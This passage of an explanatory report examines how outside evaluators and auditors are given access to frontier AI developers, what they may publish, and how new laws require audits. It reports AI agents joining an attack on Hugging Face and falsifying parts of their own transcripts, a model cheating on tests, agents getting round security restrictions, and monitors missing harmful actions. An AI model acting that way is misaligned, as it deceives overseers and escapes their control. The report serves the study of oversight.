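| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio's review of the August risk report is in the first tier. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after this one.

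In September, before the METR announcement, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, an AI business Accenture owns, was to lead the work. The plan was to test capabilities, attack safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. In October, Anthropic said that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage and had more limited access, so Faculty didn't yet have employee-like access, despite the "embedded" label.

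Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, while METR takes no payment for evaluations. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may still do good work, but these business ties give readers more reason to want METR's opinion as well.

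### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It gave each a different question:

| Evaluator | Question | Material | Length and staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | How did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records | One assessment agreed; a second, on monitoring, agreed only in outline |
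| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, with raw chains of thought; selected tests; many transcripts; safety case documents | Six weeks from early December; a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 |
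| Goodfire | What can a model's internals reveal about problems during training? | Internal models and systems, examined with Goodfire's own tools | Goodfire's researchers work with OpenAI's |

Apollo Research will look for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment, its successors' alignment, or the controls on it. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things to investigate: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last two would be almost impossible to assess from outside. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can still withhold material on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

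Transluce has described the terms of its access to OpenAI in unusual detail. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The planned follow-up would also cover how test results affect decisions to release a model, which outsiders have struggled to work out from system cards.

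Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, so its work seems the closest to white-box access, which no outsider had tried on a closed model as of January. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If so, OpenAI has given the most access to the evaluator with the least responsibility to inform the public.

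### Altman's pledge

Critics argue that the November arrangements fall well short of the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told the American broadcaster NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches the team.

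An employee worried about monitoring might well keep quiet under those conditions, especially after the October dismissals. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they had to negotiate when Altman had already made a public commitment.

In October, METR had proposed a wide survey of misaligned behaviour, in which evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive".

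OpenAI describes the arrangements more favourably. It says evaluators get some of the internal resources its researchers have, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described this as deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The company told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

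OpenAI also linked the work to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September in which it promised independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz accepts that the November arrangements plausibly satisfy the accord, but he objects that OpenAI mentioned the accord and not Altman's stronger pledge. He takes the omission as a sign that OpenAI may be backing away from the pledge.

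The critics are right about access, and Transluce, one of the evaluators, agrees, stating that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It is less certain whether OpenAI has broken the pledge, because Altman could still honour it with a later arrangement. The follow-up with Transluce and the unfinished agreement with METR will be early evidence of whether OpenAI intends to do so.

### Google, Meta and xAI

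Google, Meta and xAI have also signed the White House accord but have given outsiders much less detail about how they will carry it out. Google and Meta took part in METR's May assessment. xAI did not, though METR's *Featured Research* lists it among the companies that have provided access and computing credit for METR's work.

Google has tried a different approach to secrecy. In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests that run in a cryptographically secure environment. "Double-blind" suggests that the evaluator can't copy the model and the developer can't see the questions. This would help with private benchmarks, because a developer that has seen the questions could train its next model on them. But an evaluator couldn't use these tests to find out whether Google's staff respond to alarms.

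### What six people can examine

Even evaluators with full access can't read everything. If six people each spent 20 hours a week reading records of what AI agents did, at five minutes a record, they would get through 1,440 a week, or about 24,000 in four months. OpenAI's simulation of staff using Astra for coding alone had more than 54,000 tasks.

A sample can still be informative. If the team reads 1,440 of those records, chosen at random, and finds no serious misbehaviour, the true rate is probably below about 0.2%. That rules out a common problem, but the 54,000 records could still include up to about 110 serious cases. The calculation doesn't work if the company picks the records.

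Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of examiners whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience to draw on. He expects METR to spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents.

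AI can do some of the reading, with mixed results. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Evaluators who use AI to look for misbehaviour by AI also need some way to check the AI they use.

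Small teams do better with narrow questions. The two researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring in the summer found several new vulnerabilities in only three weeks. The narrow scope of the November assessments isn't necessarily a fault, because four teams that each answer one question well may be more useful than one team that tries to survey the whole company.

How freely METR can choose what to examine depends on the company. OpenAI selected the training run, and METR decides what to look for within it. At Anthropic, METR can assess risks, incidents and the company's practices, so it has much more freedom to follow up something unexpected. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and the alignment of models. It also recommends that assessments be continuous, since a company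 can change its practices soon after an assessment team leaves.

OpenAI's November assessments cover alignment thoroughly and monitoring in part. None is mainly about what OpenAI's agents have permission to do, although the summer pilot had found a way for Codex agents to get round security restrictions. Mowshowitz points out that none is meant to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack, but the agreed assessment is about a training run.

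## Who decides what evaluators may publish

Six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal systems much as its own risk teams do, but the public learns only what METR is allowed to publish about them. An evaluator's right to publish without the developer's approval therefore matters to outsiders as much as its access. An evaluator with full access and no right to publish might help the company fix problems, but outsiders would still have to rely on the company's own account.

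Publication terms differ between companies, and even between evaluators at the same company. In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute gave developers a list of possible arrangements, from publication without approval to a report that the company releases after a review. It told them to select more than one if their evaluators had different terms.

### Four sets of terms

Under the strictest terms, the developer approves the whole text. METR wrote its June 2026 summary on GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that the review was only for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. METR was free to publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk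 that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

METR's account is good evidence that OpenAI did not abuse this power in June. OpenAI even approved the unflattering finding about Sol's cheating. But METR's main conclusion was that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, which OpenAI had good reason to approve, so it is unknown what OpenAI would have done with the opposite conclusion.

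Evaluators in Anthropic's first tier, such as SecureBio, also need approval to publish.

OpenAI used somewhat looser terms for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators could always describe the scope and terms of their work in outline. Their report opens with a statement on whether OpenAI removed anything important that they couldn't describe in the text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, includes a similar statement. Readers can learn from these statements whether an omission matters, but they have to trust the evaluator's judgment of what is important.

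Under Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to OpenAI staff only if it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

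Among evaluators with inside access, those in Anthropic's second and third tiers have the most freedom to publish. They don't need approval, and Anthropic can only require narrowly defined redactions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples of what it can redact. According to Reuters, METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

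Evaluators who use only public models need nobody's permission, but they also can't see anything that the public can't.

### One finding, four reports

Suppose an evaluator tests the monitor that watches a company's internal coding agents. The company has told the public that the monitor is effective, but the evaluator finds that it misses a third of an unreleased model's harmful actions. The cause is a new design that keeps much of the model's reasoning out of the notes the monitor reads. An engineer tells the evaluator that managers have known about the problem since March.

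| Terms | How often the monitor fails | Why it fails | What managers knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the whole text | Published only if the company agrees | Published only if the company agrees | Published only if the company agrees |
| Redaction of any non-public information | Perhaps a vague phrase such as "a substantial share" | Probably removed, perhaps with a note that something is missing | Probably removed |
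| Apollo's terms | Probably the figure, and at least the conclusion that the monitor is unreliable | Probably removed, with an explanation of how this affects the conclusion | Published with an attestation or independent proof; otherwise, perhaps only that the company declined to attest |
| Anthropic's upper tiers | The figure | Probably removed as architecture, with a public objection if the evaluator disagrees | Probably published, unless it involves privileged information |

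If the company withholds approval under the first set of terms, readers see no report and can't tell whether the evaluator found a problem, found nothing or never ran the test. Selective approval also makes the published reports unrepresentative. Suppose evaluators complete 20 reviews in a year and six find something serious. If companies approve all 14 favourable reviews but only two of the six unfavourable ones, the public sees 16 reports, of which one in eight is unfavourable, compared with almost one in three of all completed reviews.

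Announcing a review before it starts helps with this, because people will at least know to ask why if an expected report doesn't appear. Apollo, for example, has told the public to expect two reports from its work at OpenAI.

The rule on conversations with staff could greatly affect the third report. A company would probably decline to attest that its managers had known since March, because it would be admitting that it had misled the public. The evaluator would then need independent proof, such as a dated message between managers, but none of OpenAI's evaluators can read its internal Slack. Limiting evaluators' access can therefore limit what they publish, even without any redactions.

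Still, the rule can prevent errors, because the engineer might be repeating a rumour or might have misunderstood what the managers knew. It also keeps out unsupported good news, such as an employee's assurance that the monitor has since improved. Boise State Public Radio reported that OpenAI told NPR that evaluators have a process for getting statements from the company about things they learn informally. The value of that process depends on how often OpenAI agrees to confirm embarrassing information.

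Even under Anthropic's most permissive terms, readers might not learn why the monitor failed. That would matter outside the company, because a competitor's monitor with a similar design might have the same problem.

Transluce may have trouble publishing even the first column. According to Mowshowitz, it can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one. If the monitor failed only on such a model, Transluce could apparently tell OpenAI but not the public.

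### The October negotiations

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Days after that, Anthropic announced METR's terms, which gave the company less control.

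By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings. Reuters did not report why Anthropic's position had changed. The change seems to have started before Reuters published its account, so it probably wasn't just a response to bad publicity, though Amodei's public promise would have been awkward to abandon.

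Both companies replied to the report. Anthropic said it was inaccurate to describe all its discussions with evaluators as an attempt to gain significant control over publication. That wording leaves open whether the description was accurate for some of them. Anthropic said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learned how its models worked and built a relationship with the company.

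This mostly fits the tiers that Anthropic announced a few days later. SecureBio is a partial exception, because it still needed approval for its second review of an Anthropic risk report. SecureBio knows that Anthropic will read its work before deciding whether to give it more freedom to publish.

OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But it had formally held the right to approve METR's June post on Sol. Either OpenAI had changed its terms by October, or it saw that approval as a check for confidential information, as METR had informally understood it.

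Reuters also saw a contract that let a company stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information. Technology companies typically put such terms in their agreements with other firms. But in an evaluator's contract, the definition of "confidential" can determine what the public learns about safety. If it covers everything the evaluator sees inside the company, the company can remove all the evidence for a conclusion without changing the conclusion itself.

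Under its November terms, OpenAI lets evaluators publish after it has redacted confidential information. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate and sets different terms for each one. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The objection is stronger for Transluce than for Apollo, which has some protection against redactions that merely hide bad news.

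### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had already redacted parts of a very unfavourable report, the one on the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, describes how the work went.

OpenAI initially planned to have the evaluators on site from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back on 15 and 16 August and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts.

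The investigators had often seen the term "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages and had taken it for a stage in a project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name and usually referred to one that had assigned work to hundreds of others. If they had stopped after two days, they might have published a report that missed the main organiser.

The evaluators had no right to the second and third visits, and they thank OpenAI for offering both. But they could write about gaps in the data, and OpenAI may have preferred to supply more transcripts rather than let the public read that some were missing. If so, the freedom to publish their report's limitations also helped them get better access.

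OpenAI's redactions most clearly affected what the public can read of the agents' chains of thought. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted these working notes directly more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. Readers can still follow what happened, but they lose some of the exact wording, which can matter in judging whether an agent knew it was doing something wrong.

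OpenAI also removed some figures on the length of the transcripts and part of the name of the agent that had done so much organising, again for intellectual property reasons. Outsiders can't judge whether that part of the name is a trade secret. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they note in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Besides the redactions, the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI gave feedback. They disclose in a footnote that METR relies on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a report like theirs might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting, though they stand by their conclusions.

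OpenAI's influence did not suppress the main findings. The investigators reported that about 700 agents joined the attack and that agents had worked out how to falsify parts of their own transcripts. Any softening is more likely to be in the emphasis, and readers can't detect that without seeing the earlier drafts. Few evaluators would have admitted to this pressure, and others who depend on companies' goodwill probably feel it too.

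Regardless of what OpenAI redacted, the agreed scope also limited the report, because it excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. Yet in July METR had argued that outside investigators should ask whether training had caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was closer to the narrower kind.

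A commenter on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted to the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes. The agency gets its powers from the law, so it doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate. The commenter suggested that if companies wouldn't offer such terms, legislation could require them to after sufficiently severe incidents.

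### What developers could lose

Developers have good reasons to want some control over what evaluators share. An evaluator who sees how a company trains its models could take that knowledge to a competitor, for example by accepting a job there. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about this. Both may also sell shares to the public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, so a leaked technique could be very expensive.

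The measures under discussion in October included having employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Observation would protect secrets, but staff would probably say less about their managers with a colleague watching. A ban on working for two companies at the same time is more reasonable for individuals than for whole organisations, because an organisation-wide ban would prevent METR from having six people at Anthropic while doing the assessment it has agreed with OpenAI.

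METR already knows how to keep such teams apart. In February 2026 it explained that it sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". For an unreleased model, only the researchers working on the evaluation can produce or see the model's output. They call the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and by default call its developer the "playful-panda lab", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is.

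New employees at METR practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns staff about less obvious leaks, such as a calendar entry shown on the display outside a meeting room, or a bet on a prediction market about something they know from work. Even confirming that METR doesn't have access to a model can reveal something, because people can work out the rest by elimination. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

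Under METR's policy, staff should base their comments about developers on public information. Except in official communications, they should also avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to managing a certain task, because these could reveal what METR knows about an unreleased model. As a result, what METR learns in confidence reaches the public mainly through formal reports, which companies have usually had a chance to redact.

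Two incidents in 2026 showed that the developers' concern about security has a real basis. In March, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive data put an AI-written application on the public internet. A fault in the application silently switched off its login. An attacker found it, asked an AI agent running on it for its access key, and used the key for three weeks. The attacker used up about $600,000 worth of free credits that a developer had given METR for public models. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often produce heavy traffic and strange errors, and because nobody was billing it for the usage.

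In May, after a tip-off, METR saw attackers systematically probing its systems, possibly in search of access to the newest models. Around the same time, it had accidentally left open a route into a database of unpublished results. The database was supposed to contain only data on non-sensitive models, but some sensitive output had got in by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had briefly probed the same route, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw.

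METR (2026) believes that no sensitive information was accessed in either incident, but treated both as near misses. It hired a security lead, increased its monitoring and separated its public systems from its internal ones. It had obtained a recognised security certification before the incidents, so a developer can't rely on a certificate alone.

The incidents are a stronger reason to limit what evaluators store than to control what they publish. A thief who copies a database of unreleased results does the same damage whether or not the company approved the published report. Anthropic has given METR's embedded team company hardware, which may reduce how much data METR has to keep on its own systems.

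METR showed its post about the incidents to several of the AI companies it works with before publishing it, and made minor wording changes after they commented.

### What evaluators asked for

Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter in September. According to Reuters, they asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI.

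METR published a more detailed proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its terms. METR wants to analyse three risks inside companies and tell the public about them: internal incidents and whether training hides evidence of worse misalignment; whether internal agents could get away with serious harm; and how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI. It asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

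Employees would find it easier to speak freely in interviews without a company observer, especially after the October dismissals at OpenAI. Timely publication matters because a company could weaken a report just by prolonging a dispute over redactions. If a review of a model's safeguards appears three months after the model is released, customers will already have decided whether to use the model, and the company may have a newer one.

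METR did not ask companies to give up redactions, and OpenAI had said in September that evaluators should control their findings, so the two sides' stated positions are fairly close. They disagree about who decides whether something is a secret. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that arguments arise because information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be needed to judge a model's risk. Under Anthropic's terms, the company decides these disputes within the agreed categories, and METR can then object in public.

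A public objection puts some pressure on the company, because readers will wonder what it is hiding. But METR can't show them the passage, and they may be unable to tell whether the redaction is justified or evasive. It would help if METR could at least say that the missing passage made the risk look higher. CNA and Reuters do not report whether the terms allow METR to say this.

### Payment, other business and the next invitation

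An evaluator can depend on a developer in several ways, and refusing payment removes only one of them. A paid evaluator may worry about losing the fee. Tom's Guide reported in October that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, but was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations and needs it less than most nonprofits do. In August it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. It does accept free computing credits, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation. METR says it also uses companies' credits and access for research and engineering, so it gets some benefit from them beyond the evaluations. But $400,000 is less than 1% of $71 million, and METR could probably buy the credits if a company stopped providing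 them.

An evaluator that charges little or nothing for a review might still soften it to protect a much larger business partnership with the developer. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic seems to be the kind of tie that the open letter opposes.

Goodfire may have a less common conflict of interest as an evaluator of OpenAI, because its owners might one day sell to the company. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. The refusal suggests that Goodfire isn't simply trying to please a buyer, but a statement about fees wouldn't reveal the possible conflict. OpenAI has said that conflicts should be disclosed, and a serious takeover approach seems an obvious thing to include.

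The developer's power to end access is probably the hardest of these problems to solve, because no donor can replace what the developer provides. METR lists 15 model evaluations and marks 12 of them as partnerships with a developer. It did the other three without any company's involvement, on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. If OpenAI and Anthropic ended METR's access, it could still test their public products, but not the models and monitoring they use internally.

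A company doesn't have to threaten anyone for this to have an effect. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI who now runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know something is expected in return for their privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. Apollo's work at OpenAI lasts four months and Transluce's initially lasts six weeks, so OpenAI can end either relationship just by not arranging another assessment.

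Ending access can now damage the company's reputation because it has named its evaluators in public. If Anthropic ended METR's access a month after an unfavourable report, people would notice and probably suspect retaliation. A longer guaranteed term would protect evaluators better, especially if it ran past the publication of their first report. A rule requiring the company to explain publicly why it ended or declined to renew an arrangement would also protect them better.

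## Auditors, standards and accreditation

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can decide not to invite the evaluator back. From January 2028, a new Illinois law will require large developers to hire an auditor every year. This will make it harder for them to avoid outside checks, but they will still be able to choose the auditor.

### What an audit adds to an evaluation

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean any measurement or analysis of an AI system or the organisation running it. In an audit, a qualified outsider systematically examines a company's records, technology and claims, then gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard.

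Suppose a company promises in its safety framework that a monitor will watch every internal coding agent. An evaluator who tests the monitor might report that it misses a third of harmful actions, without saying whether that breaks a promise. An auditor starts from the promise, asks for the year's records, finds out when the monitor was off and who approved that, and signs an opinion on whether the company did what it said it would. A careless auditor might be sued or lose their licence.

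By this definition, METR's work on Claude Opus 5.5 was an evaluation, since METR said it did not aim to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report came closer to an audit. Brundage and colleagues count it among the first audits of a frontier developer, though at the lowest of the four levels they propose. METR had unredacted documents and gave an opinion, but it had no legal right to them and no official standard to apply.

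### Why audit the whole company

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Their contracts were usually confidential and varied between jobs. Most assessments covered a model at a single point in time, with no follow-up to check for changes. Evaluators also focused far more on what models could do than on how companies managed those models. The embedded teams that started work in late 2026 address some of these problems, but only at Anthropic and OpenAI.

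The paper recommends auditing the company as well as the model, mainly because an auditor can be right about one part and still be wrong about the whole. It calls this an abstraction error and describes four ways it can happen. An auditor might examine the best-behaved product while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company. The company might change a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. Parts that are safe separately might be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might carry out the same task in pieces as an agent. Finally, a company might protect its public product well but its research poorly. Someone who steals a model can run it without the company's filters, and at least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

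The attack on Hugging Face involved the first of these errors. An auditor could have examined GPT-5.6 Sol as customers used it and correctly concluded that its safeguards were sound, but an internal prototype did most of the damage.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Records of computing power can reveal a training run that the company did not disclose. Interviews can show who is responsible for an alarm and whether anyone felt able to stop a test. A small team would struggle to cover all of this well, so they suggest that a lead auditor bring in specialists in fields such as biology and security.

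### Four levels of assurance

The paper's AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, are a scale of how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They cover the company as well as its models, unlike the access levels AL1 to AL3 that Charnock and colleagues proposed for testing models.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Evidence | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on and off; chain of thought; written assurances; interviews with key staff | Obvious dangers in one system; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Hidden abilities; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
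| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Also samples of logs, computing records, incident information, safety cases and interviews across departments; the auditor repeats some of the company's tests | Negligence; cherry-picked results; departures from policy in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Also the internals of every model, training data and internal messages on safety; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
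| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections, unannounced visits and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible, but thought both might be possible during 2027 with heavy investment.

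The events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show what a more expensive audit might find. An AAL-1 audit in June would probably have found, as METR did, that Sol cheated on tests, but revealed little about the company's monitoring. An AAL-2 auditor could have asked about earlier incidents and, if the sample included hacking tests, heard about the unauthorised internet use that a team noticed in May. An AAL-3 auditor with continuous access would have had a good chance of seeing the alarms of 27 June and 5 July and asking why the tests resumed on 7 July. An AAL-4 audit might have added little, because OpenAI's main problem seems to have been that it didn't understand its own warnings.

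The levels describe how much evidence supports an opinion, not whether the opinion is favourable, so a company could advertise an "AAL-2 audit" and hope that customers read it as a safety rating. The paper also doesn't attach probabilities to the levels, so "moderate" may mean different things to different auditors. Its many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SaferAI, which have an interest in the proposal because they could be hired if auditing spreads.

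### Illinois, California and the White House

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law largely follows those of California and New York, but adds the first American requirement for outside audits of AI developers. It applies to frontier developers with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). It takes effect in January 2027, but large developers' duties on safety frameworks and audits begin in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

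According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must be independent and suitably experienced and must receive all necessary materials, but has to follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The developer hires the auditor and presumably pays it. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

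The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. How much a company must show depends on its own framework, because the auditor checks compliance with that framework. A company that promised only to monitor its agents "as appropriate" could get a clean report with very little monitoring. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, describes the test as compliance with the law's requirements for frameworks. That might let an auditor object to a framework that omits a required topic, but probably not to one that covers every topic weakly.

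The fines are also small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An AAL-2 audit costs roughly $1 million, so a company that skipped its first audit might break even, apart from the damage to its reputation.

California has so far concentrated on who is fit to audit AI. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws. SB 813 directs the state to set up a way of qualifying and designating "independent verification organisations", according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a commission to write two sets of standards, one for meeting legal requirements and one for substantially exceeding them,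 according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

SB 813 appears to let developers decide whether to hire a verification organisation. If so, the developer also chooses and pays the organisation, and their contract determines what the organisation may see and publish, unless the state's standards add requirements. The law could still matter outside California, because a developer looking for an auditor to meet Illinois's requirements might choose one that California has designated. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, also had a co-author on Brundage and colleagues' paper.

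The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, includes a promise to use an external auditor, Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so each company can decide which auditor to use, how much access to give it and whether to publish any report. OpenAI has linked its November assessments to the accord, but they are closer to evaluations than to audits because none checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

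### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), goes much further than Illinois. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July. The bill contains two kinds of check.

The first is an annual audit of compliance with the developer's own framework, much like the one in Illinois. It would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so a well-funded laboratory with modest sales would have to comply. The developer could pay the auditor, but couldn't make payment depend on the result. The auditor would have a right of access to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer could require auditors to read documents on its premises and could restrict note-taking. A lead auditor would sign the report.

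The second check would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a verification organisation, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to judge whether their framework and safeguards were adequate, including for models that only staff use. In the earlier example, an auditor might confirm that a company monitored its agents "as appropriate", while the verification organisation would have to say whether that monitoring was enough.

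The verification organisation would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't delay bad news by arguing over a draft. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the organisation would have seven days to say so. It would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend use of the model, even inside the company.

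| | Who may audit | Who picks and pays | What the auditor may see | What is published |
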